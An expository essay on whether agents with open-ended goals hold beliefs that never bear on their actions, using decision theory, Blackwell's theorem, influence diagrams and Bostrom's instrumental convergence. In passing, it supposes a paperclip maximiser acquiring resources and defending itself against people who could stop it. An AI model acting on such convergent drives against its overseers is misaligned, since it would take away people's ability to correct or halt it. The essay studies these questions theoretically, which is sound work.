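# Whether an agent with open-ended goals has any beliefs that never bear on its actions

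## The argument and the terms it uses

A world model is an agent's representation of how things are and how they would change under its actions. A delivery firm's routing software has a small one: a map, a table of driving times, and a rule for working out how long a van will take by different roads. A person has a much broader one. Mathematical work on agents often uses the term more strictly. *General agents need world models*, a theoretical paper on agents that can pursue many different goals, defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function. This function gives the probability, called a transition probability, that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.

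An agent's world model usually includes idle beliefs, which never bear on its actions. For example, a van driver may have a firm opinion about how many moons Jupiter has, but being wrong about it would not affect the deliveries. One argument holds that idle beliefs are a by-product of narrow goals, because an agent whose goal is broad and long-range enough could find a use for almost any fact. The idle part of that agent's world model would shrink toward nothing, while an agent with a narrow goal would keep large parts that its experience never tests.

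Idleness matters because the results of an agent's actions can't correct an idle belief. An agent predicts what each of its options would lead to, takes one, and revises its beliefs if the result differs from the prediction. This can correct a belief only if the belief affects a prediction on which a choice rests. If the driver thinks a closed bridge is open, she learns otherwise when she reaches the barrier and has to turn round, but her error about Jupiter can last a lifetime because none of her choices depend on it. She might still lose that error by reading an astronomy book, since observation can correct a belief that no action depends on. A learner that has to predict everything it sees will lose many idle errors this way.

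This point matters to the debate over AI risk, where some writers hold that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values. In *AGI Ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but that nothing comparable pushes against a choice of goals. If a capable agent could hold large sets of beliefs that never bear on its actions, reality would correct only the beliefs that its actions or training happened to test.

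### Three strengths of idleness

Informal talk of "irrelevant" beliefs runs together three conditions that differ a great deal in how hard they are to meet.

A belief is *idle for now* if no change in it would alter the agent's current choice. Almost everything a person believes is idle for now. A driver choosing between two roads uses only a handful of facts. Her belief about where the spare key hangs doesn't affect her choice, though it will matter if she loses the other key.

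A belief is *fully idle* if no change in it would alter what the agent does in any situation it could meet. Let π(s, m) be the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in situation s when its world model is m. Then a belief b is fully idle if π(s, m) = π(s, m′) for every situation s the agent could meet and every model m′ that differs from m only in b. A correct belief about the fire exit is not idle, even if there is never a fire, because the agent could meet one. From here on, "idle" alone means fully idle.

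A belief is *nearly idle* if getting it wrong might change some of the agent's choices but would never lower its expected performance by more than a small tolerated loss, ε. Let V(m) be how well the agent can expect to do when it acts on m, where m has b right. Then b is nearly idle when V(m) − V(m′) is at most ε for every m′ that differs from m only in b. The driver's belief about whether the depot clock runs two seconds fast is nearly idle. On a rare night, getting it wrong makes her take a different road, and she loses a few seconds.

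The value of information, a standard measure in decision theory that fits these definitions, is the expected gain from learning a fact before making a choice. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on what artificial agents would want, Bostrom (2012) notes that information has zero value on this measure if the agent knows it will never affect any of its decisions. He adds that this result depends on idealised assumptions, including that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind.

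### What makes a goal open-ended

An open-ended goal is broad, so many kinds of things bear on it. It is also long-range, with no end date, and unsaturated, which means that more always counts as better. A narrow goal concerns few outcomes over a short or fixed period.

A goal's breadth and its time horizon can vary independently. Keeping everyone in a town healthy until Friday is a broad goal with a short horizon, while preserving one painting forever is a narrow goal with an endless one. Bostrom offers three deliberately odd final goals for an artificial agent: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimals of pi indefinitely, and maximising the number of paperclips in the part of the universe the agent can still affect. Counting the sand is a narrow goal with a natural end. Calculating pi is just as narrow, since only digits matter, but it has no end and no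 number of digits is enough.

An agent that wants digits without end needs computers, the computers need energy and materials, and all of it needs protection from accidents and from anyone who would rather use the energy for something else. So a goal with narrow content can still have a very wide range of facts bearing on it, because it is long-range and unsaturated. Broader content gives a fact more direct ways to matter, while a long horizon and lack of saturation give it more indirect ways, which may account for most of the facts that bear on the goal.

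### Two agents and six facts

Two agents are the running example. The first routes deliveries for a single warehouse. Its goal is to keep tonight's total driving time low. It has a fixed amount of computing time, and nothing that happens after the shift counts toward its goal. The second makes as many paperclips as possible, with no end date. This "paperclip maximiser" is a common example in writing about AI, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Assume that both agents have beliefs about the following six facts.

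| Fact | Warehouse router | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight's road closures | Bears on tonight's choices | Bears only on whatever it is moving by those roads tonight; nearly idle |
| Melting point of steel | Idle, or very close to it | Bears on how it makes wire and builds machines |
| Human psychology | A sliver bears (when customers are at home, whether drivers follow instructions); the rest is idle | Bears for as long as people can help it, trade with it or stop it |
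| Number of reachable galaxies | Idle | Bears on long-run plans, if a different plan is best for few galaxies than for many |
| Position of one air molecule | Idle | In doubt: it may affect later events, but the agent has no obvious way to use it |
| Contents of a galaxy beyond reach | Idle | In doubt: nothing the agent does can add a paperclip there |

Several of these entries, such as the melting point of steel, may not be fully idle. If a tanker caught fire under a steel bridge, a router that knew how steel behaves in heat could send its vans another way before anyone announced a closure. A belief is fully idle only if it bears on the agent's actions in no situation the agent could meet, and one can invent a situation that makes almost any fact useful, even to a router. The strict definition therefore narrows the gap between the two agents by making the narrow agent's beliefs relevant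 too. The gap returns if nearly idle beliefs are counted, because the router's expected loss from misjudging steel is tiny.

However, which beliefs count as nearly idle depends on whether ε is a fraction of the total output or a fixed number of paperclips. Tonight's closures might reduce the maximiser's output by a few thousand paperclips. That is a negligible fraction of a galaxy's output, so the belief about the closures is nearly idle if ε is a fraction, but it may not be if ε is a fixed number. An agent with an unsaturated goal prefers a few thousand more paperclips however many it already has, so anyone defending the argument in its full strength has reason to insist on the fixed number.

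The entry on reachable galaxies also shows that a fact can greatly affect how a goal turns out without affecting how anyone should pursue it. If the best plan is to expand as fast as possible whether a million or a billion galaxies are within reach, the number largely determines how many paperclips there will ever be. It is still idle, because the agent would do the same thing in either case.

### The argument in steps

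The argument has no standard published form. What follows is a reconstruction, in five steps:

1. Almost anything can help or hinder an open-ended goal.
2. If a thing can help or hinder the goal, then in some situation the agent could meet, the truth about that thing settles which action is best.
3. A competent agent takes the action that its world model ranks highest, so a change in its belief about that thing would change what it does in that situation. The belief is not idle.
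4. The broader the goal, the longer its horizon and the further it is from saturation, the fewer things there are that can neither help nor hinder it.
5. So as the goal opens up, the idle share of the agent's world model, meaning the fraction of it that is idle, tends to zero.

The strong form of the conclusion is that a fully open-ended agent has an idle share of zero. The weak form is that its idle share is smaller than a narrow agent's. If the router's share were nine tenths and the maximiser's three tenths, the weak form would be true and the strong form false. It is also possible for the strong form to be true and the weak form false, because a router that stores only its road map may have an idle share of zero, and then no agent can have a smaller one.

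The argument has three gaps. First, its opening premise covers only "almost anything", so the idle share falls to zero only if the exceptions dwindle as the goal broadens. If some class of facts is useless to every goal, however broad, the idle share levels off above zero. Second, a fact can help or hinder the goal without settling which action is best. The number of reachable galaxies, for example, may affect how much the agent can achieve but not what it should choose. Third, the premises are about things in the world, while the conclusion is about a share of the agent's model. An agent may have detailed beliefs about the few useless things and hardly any about the many useful ones.

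An agent that investigates everything may still have idle beliefs, which never bear on its actions. People sometimes argue otherwise because an agent cannot tell in advance which knowledge will turn out useful, so one that wants to do as well as possible must look into everything. Even if that is right, it only shows what the agent must examine. The agent may examine something and find no use for what it learns.

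The published claims closest to the strong form are all weaker than it. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay on when a controller must contain a model of what it controls, concludes that an optimal controller with the smallest possible memory must keep everything its early data reveal about the system's state, provided the range of tasks it may later face is rich enough. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not need to feel curiosity, because it could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and pursue it on that basis. Such an AI would always investigate a strange noise, would investigate a discoloured patch of ground when doing so took little effort, and would set aside time for topics that seem unimportant because experience had shown that doing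 so is useful.

The same page has a thought experiment about a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake and every technology that had the slightest chance of helping. The long horizon and the size of the prize make such a wide search worthwhile. But the agent never tries sugar cubes, which are plainly not cheesecake, and at some point it stops exploring and makes the best recipe forever. From then on, it has no use for what it learned about the other recipes unless something reopens the question. An open-ended goal can therefore justify a search that leaves the agent with a lot of knowledge it no longer uses.

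Philosophers have a parallel dispute about people. Epistemic instrumentalists hold that one should follow the norms of good belief because following them is useful. The standard objection is that some beliefs seem to have no use. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) quotes Thomas Kelly's version, on which a person can have good reason to believe a proposition even when believing it has no prospect of advancing any of their goals. "Universal" instrumentalists reply that following the norms is always useful. In *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby argues that every current version of this reply is objectionable and conjectures that no version will succeed. The parallel is imperfect because universalists defend following the norms, which might be useful as a habit even when a particular belief is not. They also have to defend their claim for people with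 ordinary ends. An agent that wants paperclips without limit is a much more favourable case, so the strong form could be true even if the universalists are wrong about people.

### Bostrom on useful and useless knowledge

The best-known discussion of what an artificial agent would want to know is a short section on cognitive enhancement in Bostrom's paper. It is part of his case for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Better reasoning generally leads to better decisions, so Bostrom expects many types of agent to want to improve their own reasoning and, for similar reasons, to value "many kinds of information". Readers could easily take this section for the strong form.

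Bostrom spends most of the section on the exceptions. One concerns coherence. An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee it a loss. Bostrom replies that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker, or that does not bet, loses little by leaving some incoherence in place, and may save mental effort. Another exception is an agent with reliable expert advisers, which may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, and when these outweigh its usefulness an agent may prefer to know less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims in search of a rock to settle on. Once it has cemented itself in place, it has little left to work out, and it digests its cerebral ganglion, a part of its brain.

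Bostrom then turns to open-ended goals. He writes that in special situations, cognitive enhancement would enormously increase an agent's ability to get what it wants. In the one he describes, the agent's final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it has a real chance of reaching superintelligence before anyone else, which might let it shape the future as it prefers. He concludes that a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement, at least in that situation.

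This is not enough to support the strong form. An unbounded goal is only one of Bostrom's two conditions, and the other concerns the agent's opportunities. A paperclip maximiser stuck in a box with no prospect of getting out meets the first condition but not the second. More important, his conclusion is about the value of thinking better, which is a general capacity. An agent can value that capacity very highly and still have no interest in most individual facts, just as a person can value good eyesight without wanting to look at every brick. Bostrom does not suggest that all information becomes valuable. In a later footnote he lists reasons why even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave some technology undeveloped, and the first is that it foresees no use for the technology.

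The sea squirt also shows another way to reach an idle share of zero, which is to discard what is no longer needed. Bostrom describes a similar calculation for goals, in which an agent has reason to delete part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. An agent could treat its beliefs the same way, and a router with scarce memory would drop the melting point of steel. A small idle share therefore doesn't by itself show that everything has become relevant, since the agent may only have deleted beliefs that weren't worth storing.

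Another case in his paper blurs the line between narrow and open-ended goals. An agent that maximises expected utility wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that 32 paperclips meeting the specification exist, which is never quite one because, for example, it might have miscounted. So it keeps counting and testing them. Each check raises the probability by less than the one before, but the agent goes on checking, and acquiring resources to check with, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility and checking sacrifices nothing it cares about. Its effort therefore has no limit, even though its goal is narrow and a thirty-third paperclip has no value to it.

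An agent in this position needs a great deal of knowledge. Its count could be wrong because a sensor is faulty, its memory is corrupt, someone is deceiving it, or steel corrodes in a way it had not considered. Its beliefs about optics, human motives and metallurgy therefore all bear on what it does next. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, to compute better uses for the planet and to build stronger defences around it.

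The router in the running example escapes this only because it has a fixed amount of computing time and nothing after the shift counts. With unlimited time and the goal of making the night's deliveries as certain as possible, it would have a reason to study tanker fires. The two agents therefore differ partly in the content of their goals and partly in whether anything makes them stop. People who say that narrow agents have large idle regions usually have in mind agents that stop.

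### How to measure the idle share

There is no natural unit for measuring what share of an agent's beliefs never bear on its actions. The obvious candidates are facts, parameters and bits, and they can give opposite answers for the same agent.

Facts are the most intuitive unit for counting beliefs but also the least stable, because the count depends on how the facts are divided. If the router's map has 4,000 stretches of road, the router may hold one belief (the map is right), or 4,000, or many more if "no flood on Mill Lane" and "no parade on Mill Lane" count separately. Splitting one idle belief into a hundred idle parts raises the idle share without changing the agent. Beliefs that are idle individually can also affect actions together. If the router stores an address three times and goes by the majority, changing any one copy has no effect, so each copy is idle on its own, but changing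 two to the same wrong address sends the van to the wrong house.

Parameters, the stored numbers that make up a model, are easy to count, but they do not correspond one-to-one with beliefs. In a neural network, beliefs typically share parameters, with each belief spread across many of them. A network could therefore have many idle beliefs but almost no idle parameters, because nearly every parameter would also contribute to some belief that affects the agent's actions.

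Bits have the best-developed theory. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to separate the information a physical system has about its surroundings into "meaningful" and "meaningless" bits. Their method is to scramble some of the correlation between the system and its environment, let both run for a period τ, and see whether the system becomes worse at keeping itself in existence. A bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to starve within a year if it is moved to a random forest, so its memory of the hiding places is meaningful. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to have crumbled after a year, so the information they carry about their fields is meaningless. The amount of meaningful information is the smallest amount the system can retain with no loss of viability. Its ratio to the total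 is what they call semantic efficiency, which ranges from zero to one. If "stays in existence" is replaced with "achieves its goal", one minus the semantic efficiency is an idle share in bits.

The substitution conflicts with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's aim of finding a measure that does not depend on goals an outside observer assigns. They stress that their answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, what starting conditions one assumes, and the timescale τ, and the dependence on τ carries over here. The bird's memory is very useful over a year and presumably of very little use over five minutes. A longer horizon can make idle bits useful without changing what the agent knows, as one would expect from the argument for a shrinking idle share.

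The measure also misses beliefs that are wrong in ways unconnected with the facts, because it counts only correlation with the environment. If the driver made up her mistaken figure for Jupiter's moons, it comes to zero bits. The reason to care about idle beliefs is that their errors go uncorrected, and the measure leaves out many of those errors.

A simulation shows that an agent can gain many more bits of information without living much longer. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a simple forager that moves across a plane, burns fuel, and turns toward any food within range of its sensor. The simulation added noise to the sensor, from η = 0 (perfect aim) to η = 1 (a random direction), and ran the forager 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels. Each sighting of food gives the forager log₂(1/η)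 bits about where to go, which grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. But the forager's expected lifetime hardly changes below a critical noise level η_c, and falls sharply above it.

So the forager needs about log₂(1/η_c) bits per sighting, and the rest make almost no difference. Its idle share in bits is

1 − log₂(1/η_c) / log₂(1/η).

If the critical level were 1/16, for example, the forager would need four bits. A sensor good to one part in 256 would give it eight bits, half of them idle, and a sensor good to one part in 65,536 would give it sixteen, three quarters of them idle. As the sensor improves further, the idle share approaches one. If we count facts instead of bits, the idle share is zero, because the forager knows only the direction of the nearest food, and its life depends on that fact. Strictly speaking, the surplus bits are only nearly idle, since Sowinski and colleagues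 report "little-to-no effect" below the threshold and do not claim exactly none. An agent with an open-ended goal and excellent instruments would likewise have surplus bits for every quantity it measured more finely than it could use.

A capable agent's model grows, partly through better instruments, and this growth is a problem for the weak form of the argument too. An agent with a broad goal has reason to learn more, and some of what it learns will be useless. Suppose the router has 1,000 beliefs, of which 900 bear on its routes, and the paperclip maximiser has a billion, of which 600 million bear on paperclips. The maximiser puts far more of the world to use, but 40 per cent of its beliefs (400 million) are idle, compared with 10 per cent (100) of the router's.

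Whether the weak form is plausible therefore depends on which agents one compares. If each agent builds a model to suit its own goal, the narrow agent may well have fewer unused beliefs. The argument is stronger if the model stays fixed and only the goal changes. This is possible with a goal-conditioned agent, which can take on many different goals and acts on whichever it currently has. If such an agent has a large model of the world and its goal is to route vans, most of its knowledge goes unused. Much of that knowledge becomes useful if the goal changes to making paperclips for ever, though the agent may no longer need to know the layout of the streets around the warehouse.

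## Decision theory on when a fact can change a choice

The argument that the share of idle beliefs shrinks assumes that if something can help or hinder a goal, then in some situation the truth about it determines which action is best. We can test this assumption with decision theory, which measures how much knowing a fact would improve a particular choice.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts, and the payoff of each act depends on which state the world is in. Before choosing, the agent could run an experiment, which in this literature means anything that yields evidence, from a laboratory test to a glance out of the window. Let P(s) be the agent's credence in state s, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U(a, s) be the payoff of act a in that state. If e stands for a possible result of the experiment, the value of information is

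VoI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

The first term is what the agent expects to get if it sees the result and then takes the act that looks best. It doesn't know in advance which result it will see, so it averages over the possible results. The second term is what it expects from the best act it could choose now.

Suppose act A yields 10 if some fact F is true and nothing if F is false, while act B yields 4 either way. An agent with credence p in F expects 10p from A, so A is the better act when p is above 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, the agent chooses B and expects 4. If it could first learn whether F is true, it would have a 20 per cent chance of switching to A and getting 10, and an 80 per cent chance of staying with B and getting 4. That averages 5.2, so learning F is worth 1.2. The value would be highest, at 2.4, if the agent's credence were exactly 40 per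 cent, where the two acts have equal expected value, and it would be zero if the agent were already certain.

Now suppose the agent can get only a weak signal, which will move its credence to either 10 or 30 per cent. It would choose B after either result, so the signal is worth nothing, even though it is evidence about F. Learning for certain whether F is true also becomes worthless if the agent gains a third act, C, that yields 12 either way. F still determines what A would yield, but the agent takes C regardless. Learning the number of reachable galaxies may be worthless to the paperclip maximiser for the same reason.

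If an agent is unsure about F, then for a single choice, learning the truth would be worth nothing exactly when no credence in F would change what it chooses (leaving ties aside). This is because each act's expected payoff changes in a straight line as the agent's credence in F goes from 0 to 1, so an act that is best at both ends is also best in between. In that case, the agent's belief about F is idle for now. It is fully idle only if no credence in F would change the agent's choice in any situation it could meet.

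The measure and the definition give different results when the agent is certain. An agent that is sure F is false puts no value on checking, because it expects to learn nothing. But its belief isn't idle, since it would choose A if it were sure that F is true. A signal can also be useless even though the belief isn't idle. The agent whose signal can only move its credence to 10 or 30 per cent has no use for that signal, but it would act differently at 50 per cent.

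### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change which act is best. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof depends on the order of two operations, adding up and picking the largest. The following table shows this for the three acts above, with credence in F at 20 per cent. Each entry is a payoff multiplied by its probability.

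| | Act A | Act B | Act C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F true (20%) | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| F false (80%) | 0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 12 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick one column, and its expected value is that column's total. An agent that learns F first can pick the largest entry in whichever row applies, so its expected value is the sum of the largest entries in each row, which is never smaller than any single column's total. If only A and B are available, learning F first gives 2 + 3.2 = 5.2, compared with 4 for choosing now. Once C is available, it has the largest entry in both rows, so learning F first gains nothing.

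Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already proved a version of Good's result in the 1920s, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds another version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that makes something more or less likely without settling it, such as a glimpse of a road sign in fog.

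Skyrms spells out the theorem's assumptions. The information must be free, and getting it must not change what the agent wants to know about. He illustrates this second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. The same acts must be available afterwards, and the agent must be certain that it will revise its credences correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees has no reason to look. Neither does a compulsive loser who will study the evidence and then choose the worst act.

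The theorem also depends on how the agent ranks its acts. It fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent has done it. Skyrms shows this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. An experimenter put $1,000,000 in a closed box if a psychological test predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if the test predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing a visible $1,000. The agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. An evidential agent refuses to look, because it reasons that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and that taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

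*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an online essay on what the proof presupposes, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. But these exceptions are little help in finding idle beliefs. Information does harm in them because it changes what the agent does or, in the match example, because getting it uses up the match. None of the exceptions gives positive practical value to information that takes no resources to get, has no side effects and can't change any act.

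Ramsey's version is the most favourable to the argument that the share of idle beliefs shrinks. As Skyrms explains, Ramsey considered an agent that chooses continuous quantities, such as how much of something to buy, when the best amount depends on whether some proposition is true. He showed that any evidence that changes the proposition's probability then has positive value.

Suppose instead that the agent sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and loses ten times the square of the distance between its setting and the truth, which is 1 if F holds and 0 if it doesn't. Its best setting equals its credence in F. At a credence of 20 per cent, it expects to lose 1.6. The weak signal, which moves its credence to 10 or 30 per cent, cuts the expected loss to 1.5, so it is worth 0.1 here, although it was worthless for choosing between A and B. A signal that moved the credence only to 19 or 21 per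 cent would be worth 0.001.

The paperclip maximiser sets many quantities, such as the thickness of a wall or the fuel load of a probe. If most of its choices are like these, far fewer of its beliefs are fully idle than one would think from a list of yes-or-no decisions. But a shift in credence one tenth the size brings only one hundredth of the benefit, so many of these beliefs would be nearly idle. The router also sets quantities, including departure times and the number of parcels per van, so some of its beliefs that would otherwise be idle lead to fine adjustments.

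### Blackwell's theorem on comparing experiments

A signal that is useless for one choice may be useful for another. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as good as another for every choice in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone could produce B's results by adding noise to A's, without looking at the world again. For example, a weather forecast heard over a crackling phone line is a garbling of the forecast itself. Blackwell's theorem is that A is at least as good as B for every agent, whatever its starting credences and payoffs, exactly when B is a garbling of A. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of his work, gives a third equivalent condition, which is that any strategy an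 agent could follow with B is also open to it with A.

Half of the theorem holds because an agent with the better experiment can add the noise to its own results and so match whatever the other agent does. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the other half geometrically. Each strategy gives every act some probability in every state, and the strategies that an experiment allows form a convex set. If the second experiment isn't a garbling of the first, it allows some strategy outside the first one's set. A plane can then separate that strategy from the set. The plane's coefficients give a payoff for each act in each state, and under those payoffs the second experiment is strictly better.

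With only two states, one can check this by comparing the credences each experiment leads to. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that the more informative experiment spreads them further apart around the same average. Learning F outright moves a credence of 20 per cent to 0 or 100 per cent, while the weak signal moves it only to 10 or 30 per cent, so no agent could do better with the weak signal than with F.

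The theorem supports the argument for a shrinking idle share because observing nothing counts as an experiment, and no experiment that can shift the agent's credences is a garbling of it. Any experiment that can shift credences is therefore strictly more useful than observing nothing in some decision problem. The weak signal becomes useful, for instance, if A yields 5 when F is true and B yields 1 either way. The two acts are then equally good at a credence of 20 per cent, and the signal is worth 0.25.

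*A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* strengthens the result by holding the agent's acts and starting credences fixed and varying only its payoffs. Whether information is useful to an agent with a real choice therefore depends on the agent's goal, and any fact the agent is unsure about is useful for at least one possible goal.

However, one agent with one goal does not face every decision problem. The theorem allows any table of payoffs, including one that rewards an agent for naming the right number of moons. The router will never meet that problem, and it isn't obvious that the paperclip maximiser will either. The maximiser faces a huge variety of smaller problems on the way to its goal, in mining, engineering, defence and bargaining, each with its own payoffs in paperclips. To get from Blackwell's theorem to an idle share of zero, one would have to show that every fact is useful in at least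 one of these smaller problems, which the theorem doesn't establish. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* reaches its conclusion by assuming something similar, that the range of later tasks is rich enough.

At the narrow extreme, an agent may face only one kind of problem. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained a model to choose which of two machine-learning programs would score higher, without predicting anything else about how either program would run. It chose correctly on 79.4 per cent of 12,438 pairs held back from training, while general-purpose language models chose correctly on 53 to 62 per cent. Most of this advantage probably comes from the 5,000 labelled pairs it trained on, since the same model scored 54.5 per cent before that training. But the result shows that an agent with one narrow choice can do well without a forecast of the whole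 run. It needs none because, by Blackwell's theorem, a forecast computed from a program's code is a garbling of the code and can't support a better choice than the best one the code already allows.

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which modelling irrelevant facts does harm. Running a program produces one bit that records success and ten irrelevant bits. The first program succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The irrelevant bits are "on" 10 per cent of the time for the first program and 90 per cent for the second. A model that must use a single rate for all eleven of a program's bits estimates about 0.16 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so an agent using it always chooses the worse program. An agent using a model fitted to the success bit alone chooses the better one. The harm depends on the model being too crude to treat the bits separately, and the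 ten bits are irrelevant only for this goal. If they recorded disk use, they would matter to an agent that also paid for storage.

### A graphical test for zero value

A causal influence diagram can sometimes show that a fact has no value, even when the payoffs and probabilities are unknown. The diagram represents a decision problem as labelled points joined by arrows. The points stand for the agent's decision, its utility (the payoff it is trying to raise) and other features of the world. An arrow into the decision means that the agent observes something before choosing, and any other arrow means that one thing directly affects another.

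In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the example of a university that wants to predict applicants' grades. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the accuracy of the prediction. A chain of arrows runs from an applicant's race through their high school, the quality of their education and their actual grade to accuracy. The predicted grade also has an arrow to accuracy. The predictor sees the applicant's high school and gender, so each has an arrow to the predicted grade. In this imaginary group of students, gender affects nothing else.

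The test looks for a route from a fact to the utility that does not go through the agent's own decision. Along a route, the arrows may point either way. Something the agent already observes blocks the route if it is a link in a chain of arrows or a common cause of its two neighbours. Where two arrows meet head to head, the meeting point blocks the route unless the agent observes it or something further downstream. If every route is blocked, the fact has no value. In symbols, an observation X has zero value if

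X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where D is the decision, Pa_D is everything the agent observes before making it, and U_D is the utility that the decision can affect. Once the agent has its other observations and has fixed its decision, X carries no further information about the payoff. For a fact that the agent doesn't observe, one first adds an arrow from that fact to the decision.

In the university's diagram, gender has no route to accuracy except through the prediction, so knowing it would not help the predictor. High school has an open route to accuracy through education and grade. Race also lies on that route, but the predictor already knows the high school, which blocks the route from race, so learning an applicant's race would add nothing. If the university hid the high school from the predictor, that route would open and race could become useful.

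Everitt and colleagues prove that for a single decision this is the best possible test based on the arrows alone. If all the routes are blocked, the fact has zero value whatever the numbers are. If at least one is open, some set of numbers would give the fact a positive value, though the actual numbers may not. The test would not detect that F is worthless when act C is available, because F still has an arrow to the payoff. The test also requires knowing the causal structure, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

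The test gives some support to the claim that a broader goal makes fewer facts irrelevant. Broadening a goal adds new utilities to the diagram, or new arrows into the existing ones. If the agent's observations stay the same, these additions can open routes but never block them. So any fact that might be useful for the narrow goal might also be useful for the broader one.

More knowledge, however, can make facts irrelevant. The predictor does not need race because it already has the high school, and a router with exact driving times for every road tonight does not need the weather forecast. An agent with excellent information about the immediate causes of its payoff may not need facts about the causes further back. A highly capable agent with an open-ended goal would presumably have both a broad goal and excellent information. The broad goal would tend to reduce the share of its beliefs that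 never bear on its actions, while the excellent information would tend to increase it.

Facts can also become useful in combination. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins with an agent that gets 1 if it matches a random bit and 0 otherwise. The agent expects 0.5 without seeing the bit and 1 after seeing it, so seeing the bit is worth 0.5. In a second version, the agent has to match a hidden bit but sees only a coded copy of it. The copy and the key that decodes it are each useless alone, but together they reveal the bit. Similarly, an encryption key is a random string that describes nothing in the world, but it is worth a great deal to an agent that holds the coded message. It is therefore risky to call a fact useless without considering what else the agent might learn.

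### Whether a long horizon makes facts relevant

An agent with no end date will make an enormous number of choices, so a fact that is very unlikely to affect any one of them may still affect one eventually. Suppose that at the agent's t-th choice, the fact has an independent chance qₜ of turning the choice, meaning that the agent would choose differently if it had the fact wrong. The chance that the fact turns at least one of the first T choices is

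1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_T).

The table shows how this chance grows in four cases. In each case, the fact has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the first choice.

| How the chance changes | After 1,000 choices | After 5,000 choices | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.001 | 63% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% with each choice | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Falls as 0.001 divided by t | 0.7% | 0.9% | 100% |
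| Is 0.01 at every choice or 0 at every choice, with a 10% chance of the former | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first three cases, let S be the sum of the qₜ. The chance that the fact ever changes a choice is at least 1 − e⁻ˢ and at most S. If S is infinite, the fact is certain to change a choice eventually. If S is finite, there is some chance that it never will, unless one of the qₜ equals 1. When q starts at 0.001 and falls by 1 per cent at each step, S is 0.1, so extending the horizon beyond the first few hundred choices adds almost nothing to the chance that the fact changes one.

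If the sum is infinite, the fact is certain to change a choice eventually, but this can take a very long time. In the third row of the table, for example, the agent must make about 10³⁰⁰ choices before the fact is more likely than not to have changed one. An agent with a very long but finite future may never make that many.

The last row shows that the result depends on the chances being independent. The fact's overall chance of changing any given choice is 0.001, as in the first row, and these chances also add up to infinity. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the fact is of a kind that never matters, however many choices the agent faces. Most doubts about whether a fact is relevant are probably like this. Someone who is unsure whether the position of a single air molecule could ever be useful to the paperclip maximiser is unsure about how the world works and what the agent can do in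 it, and these don't vary independently from one choice to the next.

Whether the qₜ shrink depends on the fact and on the agent. Facts about passing conditions, such as tonight's road closures, soon go out of date. The melting point of steel doesn't change, but the agent's belief about it could still lose its influence if the agent settles on one way of making wire and stops reconsidering that choice. A long horizon makes a fact relevant only if the agent keeps facing choices that the fact could affect.

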